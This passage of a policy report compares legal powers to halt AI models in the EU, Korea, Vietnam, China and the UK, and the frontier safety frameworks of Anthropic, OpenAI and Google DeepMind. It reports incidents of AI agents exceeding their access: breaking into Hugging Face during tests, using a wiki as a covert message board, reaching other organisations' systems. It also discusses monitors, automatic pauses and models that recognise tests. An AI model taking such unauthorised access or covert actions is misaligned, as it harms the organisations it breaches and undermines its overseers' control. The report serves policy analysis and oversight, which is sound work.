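Under Measure 4.2 of the Code, a signatory may proceed with a model's development, release or use only if it has found the systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise it has to take whatever steps are necessary, which can include holding back, restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model, and then improve the safeguards and assess the risk again. The measure covers training and internal use as well as release. However, the company itself decides whether a delay is needed, although it would lose money from one.

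The Commission's powers come from the Act itself, so they do not depend on a company's having signed the Code. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, sets out four:

- **Article 91:** demand documents and information
- **Article 92:** demand access to a model and test it, or have others test it
- **Article 93:** order a provider to meet its obligations, reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU, or withdraw or recall it
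- **Article 101:** impose a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher

The €15 million figure applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million. A developer with $18.25 billion in revenue could face a fine of about $550 million, roughly what it could owe for 27 days of defying an order under the proposed AI Kill Switch Act. The Commission can also fine a company for refusing access to a model or for giving false, incomplete or misleading answers.

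A structured dialogue usually comes before an Article 93 order. During the dialogue, the provider can offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. This could settle a dispute over Alder's safety margin without a recall. It is less suitable when an agent is already breaking into hospital networks, because any delay could allow more harm.

An EU-only restriction would be easier to carry out than the American order against Claude Fable 5, because a company can estimate its users' location more easily than their nationality. But some people would hide their location, and a recall could not remove copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

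The Code also does not require signatories to build or rehearse a way to shut a model down, even though its definition of losing control includes losing the ability to shut one down. Under one of its security measures, signatories should keep an internal registry of every device and location that stores a model's unreleased weights. The Code includes this measure to prevent theft, but the registry would also help with a shutdown, because a company that wants to stop every copy needs much the same list.

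Article 14 of the Act requires a "stop" button, but only for high-risk AI systems, so it does not fill this gap. High-risk systems are products for sensitive uses, such as software that screens job applicants, and a general-purpose model does not count as one merely because it is powerful. If a company builds such a product on Alder, the product must be interruptible, but interrupting it would leave Alder running for everyone else.

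These rules also do not apply yet. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that amendments to the Act postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The delay does not affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

### The first four months of enforcement

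The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Cornelißen reported that more than 30 companies received requests, most of which went to companies not already in informal talks with the office.

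On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. Two days later the Commission acknowledged that it had received an incident report but would not say when. OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the episode for weeks, and the Code requires companies to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. It isn't clear that this episode was serious enough to qualify.

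On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, warned that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". By then the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

In October the Commission confirmed that it had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the Hugging Face breach and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three other organisations. The AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of reporting by Euronews. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that officials sent further questions in November, asking how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing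 the replies, and formal investigations could open that month, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One likely point of dispute is the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, since the Hugging Face breach began in a test. But Commission guidelines quoted by METR count a model's lifecycle from the start of its main training run and require risk assessment throughout. Applying the Act before release fits the danger better, because an agent can harm outsiders before anyone can buy it. If the exemption covers such tests, the Commission may have no power over a model while its developer is testing it with reduced safeguards.

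### How strict is the regime?

Euronews said the start of enforcement made Brussels "the world's top AI regulator", which is arguably true for frontier models. California's SB 53 lets a developer release a model without any outside evaluation, as long as it discloses this. The EU's Code makes outside evaluation the norm, suggests a minimum testing time and requires an unredacted report. The Commission can test a model itself and order a recall without waiting for an incident, whereas US officials would have to wait for one under the AI Kill Switch Act. The Commission's enforcement powers are already law, while the American bills are still proposals.

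The argument against the Code is that the developer makes most of the important judgements. It writes the scenarios, sets the tiers, chooses the safety margin, picks the evaluators and decides whether to release. In November, several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell similarly argued in an open letter to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results, and the Commission to use its full range of powers, up to removing models from the market.

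Both descriptions are accurate, but they apply at different times. Before release, the developer largely judges itself. Afterwards the Commission can overrule it, but to do so quickly it needs enough evidence and experts. Soares reported in July that the AI Office had 145 staff, 38 of them working on AI safety. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had recommended 100 for the safety unit. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the whole office, if the 2027 budget allows.

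The Commission may also hesitate for political reasons. After it announced an €890 million fine on Google under another law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with serious consequences. Most of the leading developers are American, so recalling a frontier model would probably provoke a similar response.

An earlier deadline for the model report would give officials more influence before release. If companies had to submit the full report 20 business days before launch, the AI Office could question a doubtful safety margin while the launch was still easy to delay. Applying this rule to every model would hold up many harmless releases and overload a small staff, so it would make most sense for models that reach a new risk tier.

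## Korea, Vietnam, China and the United Kingdom

Officials in South Korea and Vietnam can demand that a running AI system stop, whereas no public authority can trigger the stop button that the EU's AI Act requires. Neither country's rules for stopping a system require the developer to have tested it for biological or cyber misuse. China assesses many services before launch and can suspend them afterwards, mainly to control unlawful content. The United Kingdom has a respected testing institute but no AI statute.

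| | Testing for biological or cyber misuse | Who can order a stop | On what ground | Must the ability to stop exist beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | General duty to assess risks | Head of any central government agency | Imminent harm to life or body | No, officials can only recommend it |
| Vietnam | No duty in the rules on incidents | State agencies responsible for AI | A serious incident, or for some older systems a risk of serious harm | No explicit duty |
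| China | Binding assessment mainly concerns content | Regulators, over a service | Refusal to correct a violation, or serious circumstances | No |
| United Kingdom | Voluntary | Nobody under an AI law | None set | No |

### Korea: a shutdown nobody has to build

Article 60 of Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, which now covers chatbots, dates from June 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. It allows an agency head to ask users of the technology, as well as its developers and service providers, for an "emergency shutdown", but only to prevent "imminent harm to people's lives or bodies".

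Officials can act before anyone has been hurt, even if the company has broken no rule. But the wording leaves out much of the damage a cyberattack can do. It would cover an agent about to disable a hospital's ventilators, but probably not one emptying bank accounts. Biological misuse raises a different problem, because a model might supply a missing step in making a pathogen months before anyone falls ill. An official who wanted to act at that point would have to argue that the harm was already imminent.

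A company can refuse a request only for "good cause", but the law does not require it to prepare for such a request. The science minister may list emergency shutdown among the "minimum necessary protection measures" and may recommend that companies adopt them. A company that ignored the recommendation could plausibly argue that it had good cause not to stop its system because it had no way to do so. California's SB 1047 would have ruled out that argument by requiring a shutdown capability before training began.

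Perez doubts that the Korean power could handle a real emergency, because it is spread across the central government and no dedicated body supports it. This arrangement has some advantage, since a health agency could act without waiting for the science ministry. But two agencies could make conflicting requests, and both might lack staff who could judge whether the model was dangerous.

The newer Framework Act on AI, in force since 22 January 2026, does little to fix this. It requires companies to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, and to monitor and respond to safety accidents. Providers of "high-impact" AI must also assign people to oversee it. The general duty does not specify tests for biological or cyber misuse, though a conscientious developer might well run both to meet it.

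If the science minister suspects a violation, officials can demand data or investigate, and the minister can then order the company to end or correct the violation. This process suits a case where a company has skipped its risk assessment, but it is much too slow to stop an agent that is already attacking someone. Korean agencies can already request an emergency shutdown under the older law. The new Act mentions that shutdown only once, in a provision on funding research into how to implement it.

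Perez's study of reported AI incidents suggests that this gap matters most for agents. He used two language models to classify 1,213 incidents and found 632 in which a stop had been possible but absent. In 506 of those, the missing element was legal authority, but for agentic systems and physical harms it was usually the technical means. The first result depends heavily on his decision to treat deepfakes on platforms as a legal problem, and the second rests on a much smaller group, since only about 120 of the incidents involved agents. Still, the study gives some reason to think that a country copying Article 60 would gain authority over agents but little control of them.

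### Vietnam: the company acts, and the state can too

Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence took effect on 1 March 2026. Perez considers its division of responsibilities the most complete of any national instrument he surveyed. After a serious incident, the developer and provider must notify the authorities and fix, suspend or recall the system. Organisations and people using the system must record and report the incident and help with the repair. State agencies verify what happened and can require a reassessment instead of suspension or recall.

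The agencies can step in while the company is still deciding what to do, whereas Californian officials might have to wait for a company to refuse, under one account of the November proposals.

The authorities can use these powers, set out in Article 12, only after an incident. If a test showed that a model could guide a novice through making a weapon, Article 12 would not let anyone suspend the model on that evidence alone. Systems already running when the law took effect have until March 2027 to comply, or until September 2027 in healthcare, education and finance. During that period, however, the authorities can have one suspended or shut down if they determine that it poses a risk of serious harm, even if no incident has occurred.

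Vietnam's preventive power over older systems comes from a transitional clause. It would make more sense to keep that power permanently and extend it to new systems, which are likely to be more capable.

Article 12 does not require companies to build a shutdown mechanism or rehearse using it, although a company that must suspend its system "promptly" has a good reason to do both. A Vietnamese business that builds its product on an American model can switch off the product, but stopping the model for everyone would require the American developer's cooperation, which the law's allocation of duties cannot guarantee.

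Other governments in the region have done less. According to Perez, Japan's 2025 AI law includes no power to halt a system, and the act Taiwan passed that December states principles.

### China: binding rules for services, voluntary ones for catastrophe

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require providers that discover illegal content to stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, and correct the problem, for example by retraining the model. Regulators can order a provider to suspend its service if it refuses to comply or if the circumstances are serious.

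The measures also provide for a security assessment and an algorithm filing. Officials assess services against the Basic Safety Requirements of February 2024, a technical document that providers "must follow" under its own terms. It does not require providers to be able to halt a model or a service. The only suspension it provides for is of users who enter unlawful material three times in a row or five times in a day. China thus has compulsory checks of a kind that the United States and Britain lack, but a service could meet the content rules without anyone finding out what its model could help a skilled attacker do.

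China's newer rules on "human-like" interactive services, such as companion chatbots, took effect on 15 July 2026 and address stopping a service more carefully. A provider that discovers a major security threat must limit functions or stop the service, and must keep the records. That duty starts earlier than the one in the proposed American AI Kill Switch Act, which would begin only with an order. The Chinese rules also require providers to set security requirements in advance for ending a service and to warn users before it closes.

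Closing a service does not delete the model behind it. App stores must refuse or remove human-like apps that break the rules, but Perez found no legal instrument that covers the hubs from which people download models. This is a large omission because China produces many of the strongest open-weight models, and thousands of people may already have the weights used by a suspended service.

China's voluntary texts come closer to addressing the catastrophic risks covered in Western frameworks. Version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which the national cybersecurity standards committee issued in September 2025, covers AI-assisted cyberattacks, loss of human control over AI, and the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. In May 2026 the same committee issued ethics and safety guidelines, which recommend maintaining human control and recommend that service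 providers set up emergency intervention mechanisms. Perez classes the guidelines as non-binding.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" as limits that a model should not cross. These lines cover biological threats, cyberattacks and several forms of loss of control, including self-replication and deception. Under the framework, developers should suspend development or release of a model that crosses a red line. When the laboratory tested leading models against the framework that month, none crossed a red line, and none reached the yellow line for cyberattacks. For biological and chemical risks, the researchers could not rule out that most of the models had reached the yellow line.

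Those models are now well over a year old, so the cyber result offers little reassurance about current ones. The biological result matters more because it was already a warning then. China's binding rules, as Perez describes them, do not require a developer to act on such a warning, and they do not allow a regulator to order a halt because a model has crossed a red line.

### The United Kingdom: expertise without powers

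The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), founded in 2023, has more experience of testing frontier models than most regulators, and helped test Claude Fable 5 before its release. But it depends on developers' cooperation, and in October 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened an inquiry into whether that was enough. The committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes a first hearing at which former OpenAI and Anthropic employees explained the safety concerns that had led them to leave. The MPs put this evidence directly to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind.

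The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) followed on 18 November, the day California released its own recommendations. It identifies ten gaps in the British framework and makes recommendations on each. Three of the gaps limit the government's ability to assess and stop a model: it has no statutory right of access to models, developers do not have to produce safety evidence before release, and nobody has the power to restrict or halt deployment. The committee also found insufficient controls on training, internal use and containment, and too few safeguards for irreversible releases, such as open weights.

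According to the committee, voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. The last of these is the most serious weakness. A company that expects an unfavourable result has the strongest reason to withhold its model, and one that has already received such a result can release the model anyway. A statutory right of access would address only the first problem. A power to stop a release would address the second, but without access, officials would have to rely on the developer's account of the danger.

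Requiring safety evidence before release would shift the burden of proof to developers. At present, an official who is worried about a model has to find the danger, perhaps with limited time and tools. Under the requirement, the developer would have to explain why release was safe, and missing tests would count against it. The government would still need to define acceptable risk, the first gap on the committee's list. The committee wants ministers accountable to Parliament to make that decision, whereas the EU's Code of Practice leaves much of it to each developer.

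If the institute itself held these powers, companies might share unfinished models and embarrassing results with it less freely, because it could block their products. The committee, which wants to protect the institute's voluntary cooperation and access to talent, stresses that the institute "is not a regulator". Parliament could instead let the institute test models and report to a separate authority that decides whether to stop them. This would only partly solve the problem, since companies would know where the results were going.

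The committee does not think powers over models are enough by themselves, so it also proposes a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. This wider approach makes sense because, as the committee acknowledges, most of the advanced models used in the country come from American and Chinese firms outside its jurisdiction.

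### The government's answer so far

In September, before the report, the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan (2026), had told the committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". On 30 November the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, questioned Prime Minister Andy Burnham, who quoted a letter from the UK AISI warning that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them. Burnham also said that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

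Burnham then set out four principles, which appear in the transcript in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026):

- **Control:** people can tell when an AI system is going wrong and intervene.
- **Transparency:** developers disclose what they know about risks and report incidents rapidly.
- **Independent verification:** outside experts check how developers manage risks, possibly from inside the laboratories.
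- **AI for good:** developers concentrate models in the hands of good actors and keep them from bad ones.

Byrne said the principles echoed his committee's report. The two overlap most on incident reporting and independent checks. The principle of control implies that a stop must be possible, but it does not specify who could order one or what evidence they would need. The fourth principle is hard to reconcile with open-weight releases, because a developer cannot choose who downloads a public model. Burnham presented all four as the start of an international conversation that Britain would lead during its G20 presidency in 2027, and did not announce a bill.

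A week later the government rejected the most direct British remedy, a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds, speaking on the BBC on 6 December, argued that Britain could do little to slow development concentrated in the United States and China, and that if it acted alone it might lose access to the models it needed for its own defence.

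Testing can help a hospital or bank understand a model before relying on it, even if it does not slow any laboratory abroad. The risk of losing access is a more serious objection, because Britain is a smaller market than the EU and a developer might postpone a British launch to avoid an extra review. But several leading developers already let the UK AISI test their models. A law could start by making that access dependable and setting the institute a short deadline, and reserve any power to delay a release for the most dangerous results.

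The day before Reynolds spoke, Blaise Metreweli, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6), called for independent researchers to have access to advanced models, including open-weight ones, before commercial release. Metreweli compared this with safety assessment in aviation and pharmaceuticals, and contrasted the institute's £80 million a year with more than £2 trillion of annual AI spending worldwide. That ratio, about 25,000 to one, overstates the shortfall because testing a model costs far less than building one and the data centres to run it, but a statutory duty to test every frontier model would still need a larger budget.

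The government hopes to agree common safeguards through a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during its G20 year. According to Business Quarter, Burnham has kept open the option to introduce protections before those negotiations end. Ministers normally have two months to reply formally to a select committee, so their reply would be due by mid-January 2027.

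## The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In most countries, developers still decide for themselves, largely under their own rules, when a model is too dangerous to train or release. Many of those rules go back to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The companies promised to set thresholds for severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company could choose its own thresholds, but the commitments contained no exception for what competitors might do.

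Four more companies joined later. By December 2025 twelve companies had published frameworks, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found conditions for halting deployment in nine of them and for halting development in eight. The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both kinds of condition. In 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, OpenAI began rewriting its framework after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and Google DeepMind made smaller changes.

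### Anthropic: one plan for itself, another for the industry

Anthropic issued five versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy in roughly the first seven months of 2026. On 2 December, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4, in effect since 8 July, as current.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". It reaches the upper one if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now limits the development of novel weapons capable of harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic's example is a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs that, without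 the model, would have to recruit one of a few hundred leading specialists.

The 2025 thresholds, which METR quotes, also covered radiological and nuclear weapons, and the higher one concerned helping state programmes with moderate resources. Replacing a scarce expert is a more specific ability, so evaluators can test for it more directly.

None of the four main thresholds in Anthropic's policy concerns cyberattacks. Two of them cover misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings and the automation of research. Anthropic restricts cyber requests, as it did with the classifiers on Fable 5, but none of these thresholds requires it to.

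Anthropic has not fixed the tests in advance either, writing that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an earlier model, it tested in trials how much the model helped novices, checked whether the model could automate steps in acquiring a pathogen, and used a public benchmark of laboratory biology. The policy now asks for a strong argument that the risk is low, whatever tests the developer chooses. Anthropic concedes that developers may disagree about what counts as a good argument.

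At the lower threshold, Anthropic plans to keep or improve its ASL-3 protections (ASL, or AI Safety Level, is its older scale). These include classifiers at least as robust as its first ones, exemptions for trusted users, red teaming, payments to outsiders who find jailbreaks, and security against theft. At the upper threshold, it plans to apply equally strong protections to a wider range of uses and to tell policymakers about the most worrying routes to a weapon.

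Anthropic recommends much stronger safeguards for the industry as a whole at the upper threshold. Even well-resourced attackers should be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably, and the security of its weights should roughly match Security Level 4, the second highest of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" these recommendations "unilaterally".

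That gap dates from version 3.0, of 24 February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The current policy has an appendix of promises that depend on what competitors do. Anthropic says it will follow its recommendations where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

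Anthropic (2026) described the rewrite as a way to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. It now publishes Risk Reports, which explain whether it thinks the benefits of training or releasing its models justify the risks, and a roadmap of safety goals that are explicitly "not hard commitments". One goal was to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological classifiers that would match everything its bug bounty participants could find. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met this goal in October, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with five months of bounty results. A public goal with a deadline and a measurable standard is easier to check than a promise of adequate safeguards, although Anthropic itself judged whether it had met this one.

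The Risk Reports are also more detailed than a list of test scores. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases its assessment of misaligned models on eight claims, the first being that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. It has sections on the limits of the argument and on what would follow if models recognised tests more often than Anthropic believes. It also includes Claude's review of the assessment, which has limited value as an independent check because Claude is the kind of system being assessed.

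Outsiders have a larger role than before. Anthropic aims to have independent experts review its Risk Reports. For models that could automate AI research, it plans a review by at least one "disinterested external party". Its chief executive writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that evaluators with access similar to an employee's have begun working inside the company.

On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In his essay, Amodei nevertheless calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The two positions are compatible because a hold on general release does not stop training or internal use. But Anthropic expects the danger of sabotage by a misaligned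 model to arise first in internal use, where a release hold does little to reduce it.

### OpenAI: two levels and an exception

OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and version 2, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), is still the latest published. It tracks biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, each with a High and a Critical level. A model at the High level significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and one at the Critical level opens a new route with no ready precedent.

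OpenAI rates a model High in biology if the model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat. It measures this assistance against the tools available in 2021. That baseline is fixed, whereas the baseline under the EU's Code can rise with each new model. OpenAI rates a model Critical if the model enables an expert to develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or if, when connected to laboratory equipment, it can complete the whole process of engineering or synthesising a dangerous agent without human help.

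Under OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches the Critical threshold for cyber if it can find and build "functional zero-day exploits", from minor to severe, for many well-protected critical systems without human help. A zero-day exploit is an attack through a flaw unknown to the software's maker. A model also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

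OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches its "High" capability level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. A model that reaches the "Critical" level also needs safeguards during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and advises the company's leadership, which makes the decision.

Astra was the first model to trigger the Critical level. OpenAI concluded on 6 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in the model, and then restricted internal work on it. Acting when such abilities cannot be ruled out is sensible because it puts safeguards in place while testing continues. OpenAI also added monitoring to every agentic use of Astra and arranged for government agencies and selected safety organisations to test the model.

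OpenAI went further on 18 August. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites both the Hugging Face breach and the evidence on Astra. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs. That is a substantial increase for a company whose main constraint is computing power.

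On 1 September, less than four weeks after the first warning, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level. Its *Path to Astra* set out the stronger safeguards for Astra's release. The framework's highest level therefore makes a release slower and more expensive but does not forbid it.

The framework also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reported. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The public announcement is the most useful of these conditions because outsiders could at least see that OpenAI had used the exception.

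*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, praises its clearer structure and its attention to misaligned models in internal use. But it objects that the sections on safeguards do not state how sure OpenAI must be that they work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI could keep its word whether the chance of disaster was one in a hundred or one in a million, because "sufficiently minimized" could describe either.

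In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which relates its practices to California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. It has risk tiers for cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, but not for self-improvement, a tracked category in the older Preparedness Framework. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes internal practices that go beyond legal requirements. A regulator may find it harder to enforce those stricter practices if OpenAI argues that only the newer document is its legal framework.

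### Google DeepMind: a safety case for release

Google DeepMind published its first Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, days before the Seoul summit. The current text, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), is version 3.1, dated 17 April. It uses "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards may pose a "heightened risk of severe harm".

In the September 2025 version, which METR quotes, a model reaches the first level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it helps "low to medium resourced actors" enough to cause additional expected harm at severe scale, compared with what they could do without generative AI. Expected harm is the size of a disaster multiplied by its probability, so a model can cross the threshold by making a very rare disaster slightly more likely. If it raised the yearly chance of an attack killing a million people from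 one in 10,000 to two in 10,000, it would add 100 expected deaths a year. Nobody can measure such probabilities precisely, and the quoted threshold gives no figure for "severe".

Google has a separate critical capability level for cyber misuse. As with its other levels, it looks for the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by a foreseeable route, and tests for those abilities throughout the model's life.

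Under Google DeepMind's framework, no model can go into broad deployment until an internal governance body has approved its safety case, a documented, structured argument that the model is safe enough. This is the clearest release rule of the three because it requires a specific document and a decision on it. But the company's own staff make that decision, and the company promises to involve outsiders only "where required or appropriate".

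*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* reviews the April update and concludes that it is an improvement overall. Google raised its security standard for misuse risks to "Security Level 2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. This is still well below the Level 4 that Anthropic recommends to the industry for novel weapons, though Anthropic does not commit to that level itself. According to the review, the new governance section is thin and there is little accountability to anyone outside the company.

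| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological threshold | Significant help to people with basic technical training; above that, replacing scarce experts on novel weapons | High: novices can create known threats. Critical: experts can create novel ones, or the model does the whole job | Uplift that adds expected harm at severe scale (wording of version 3.0) |
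| Cyber threshold | None among the four main thresholds | Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help | Critical capability level for cyber misuse |
| Tests | Not fixed in advance | Internal evaluations and expert assessments | Evaluations throughout the model's life |
| Safeguards | Classifiers, access controls, red teaming, security | "Sufficient" safeguards before release, and at Critical during development | Mitigations and security matched to each level |
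| Who decides on release | The company, with reasons in Risk Reports | Company leadership, on internal advice | Internal governance body |
| Role of outsiders | Review of Risk Reports; embedded evaluators | Selected agencies and organisations test some models | "Where required or appropriate" |
| What holds a model back | No promise to stop regardless of rivals | Safeguards judged insufficient | No approved safety case |
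| Dependence on competitors | Follows its industry-wide recommendations if confident that rivals do | May relax requirements if a rival releases without comparable safeguards | Full benefit of security measures depends on wide adoption |

### Safety cases for training runs

A decision at release comes too late if a model causes harm during training, as OpenAI's agents did in their cyber tests. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) proposes making the decision earlier. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

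Engineers in other industries have long used safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines them as "structured, defensible arguments" about a system's safety in the particular setting where it will be used. For an AI model, the argument can take three forms: the model lacks the ability to do serious harm, external controls would stop it, or it is unlikely to try. A developer cannot make the first argument for a model like Astra, whose cyber abilities are already at the Critical level. The developer has to show that its controls work, that the model is well behaved, or preferably both.

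OpenAI's guidelines follow this logic. The case must cover alignment training (teaching the model to behave as intended), containment and real-time monitoring. Developers should look for faulty training tasks that reward cheating, and for signs that a model changes its behaviour when it recognises a test. They should attack their own test environments continually and keep records that nobody can alter. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes how the company would then decide on a run:

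- A colleague outside the case's authorship writes a dissent report, which looks for flaws and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team must respond.
- Senior leaders review the case. They include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
- During training, a priority safety alert that nobody acknowledges within a set time pauses the run automatically.
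- If a new problem, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the case, staff activate a plan to pause every affected run.

The individual veto is an improvement on a majority vote, since one worried executive can stop a run. But all the executives still work for the same company and face the same pressure to keep up with rivals. OpenAI tries to counter this pressure by holding the leaders of a run accountable for its safety case in their performance reviews, and by giving auditors enough access to check it.

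The automatic pause may be the strongest measure, because it stops training without anyone having to decide to. But an engineer could keep the run going by acknowledging an alert in time, without understanding or fixing its cause. A monitoring system that catches nearly every known kind of misbehaviour will also raise many false alarms, which encourages quick acknowledgements. A stricter rule would keep the run paused until someone had explained the most serious alerts.

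OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI was already putting the guidelines into practice when it published them. 杨 (2026) reported in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* that OpenAI paused training of its newest models at about the same time, after more reports of agents gaining access to sensitive areas and behaving unexpectedly. By 23 October, OpenAI had published *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which describes the stronger defences with which training would resume.

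OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November) then divided the company's controls into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Training now takes place without an internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitors detect that the model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). For research systems, OpenAI also has a mechanism to halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. The High and Critical levels in the 2025 framework are less precise than that figure.

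### How the frameworks scored

In December 2025, researchers at the non-profit SaferAI published the most detailed comparison of the frameworks so far, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025). They scored all twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs its own decisions. A framework that included every practice in full would score 100%.

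Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would have scored 54%, so most could have tripled their scores by copying commitments their competitors had already made. Governance had the most room for improvement, with a median of 20% compared with 75% for the combined best practices. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and most had no senior executive dedicated to risk.

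To do well on pausing, a company would set a measurable level of danger, pair it with a measurable standard for its safeguards, and commit to stop development or deployment if it could not meet that standard. Most of the frameworks fell short. They used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions such as pausing, and often did not make clear who had the final decision or a veto. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. METR's count of eight frameworks with conditions for halting development therefore gives too favourable an impression, because a framework can include such conditions and still let the company continue when they are met.

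The scores rate only what companies have written down, so a careful company with little documentation could score below a careless one that ignores its own good framework. The researchers also checked whether a commitment was present without judging its quality, and another team might have weighted the criteria differently. An industry only a few years old was also bound to score badly against aviation. The low marks for governance are harder to excuse, because companies can name a risk officer or set up an internal audit without any advance in AI research.

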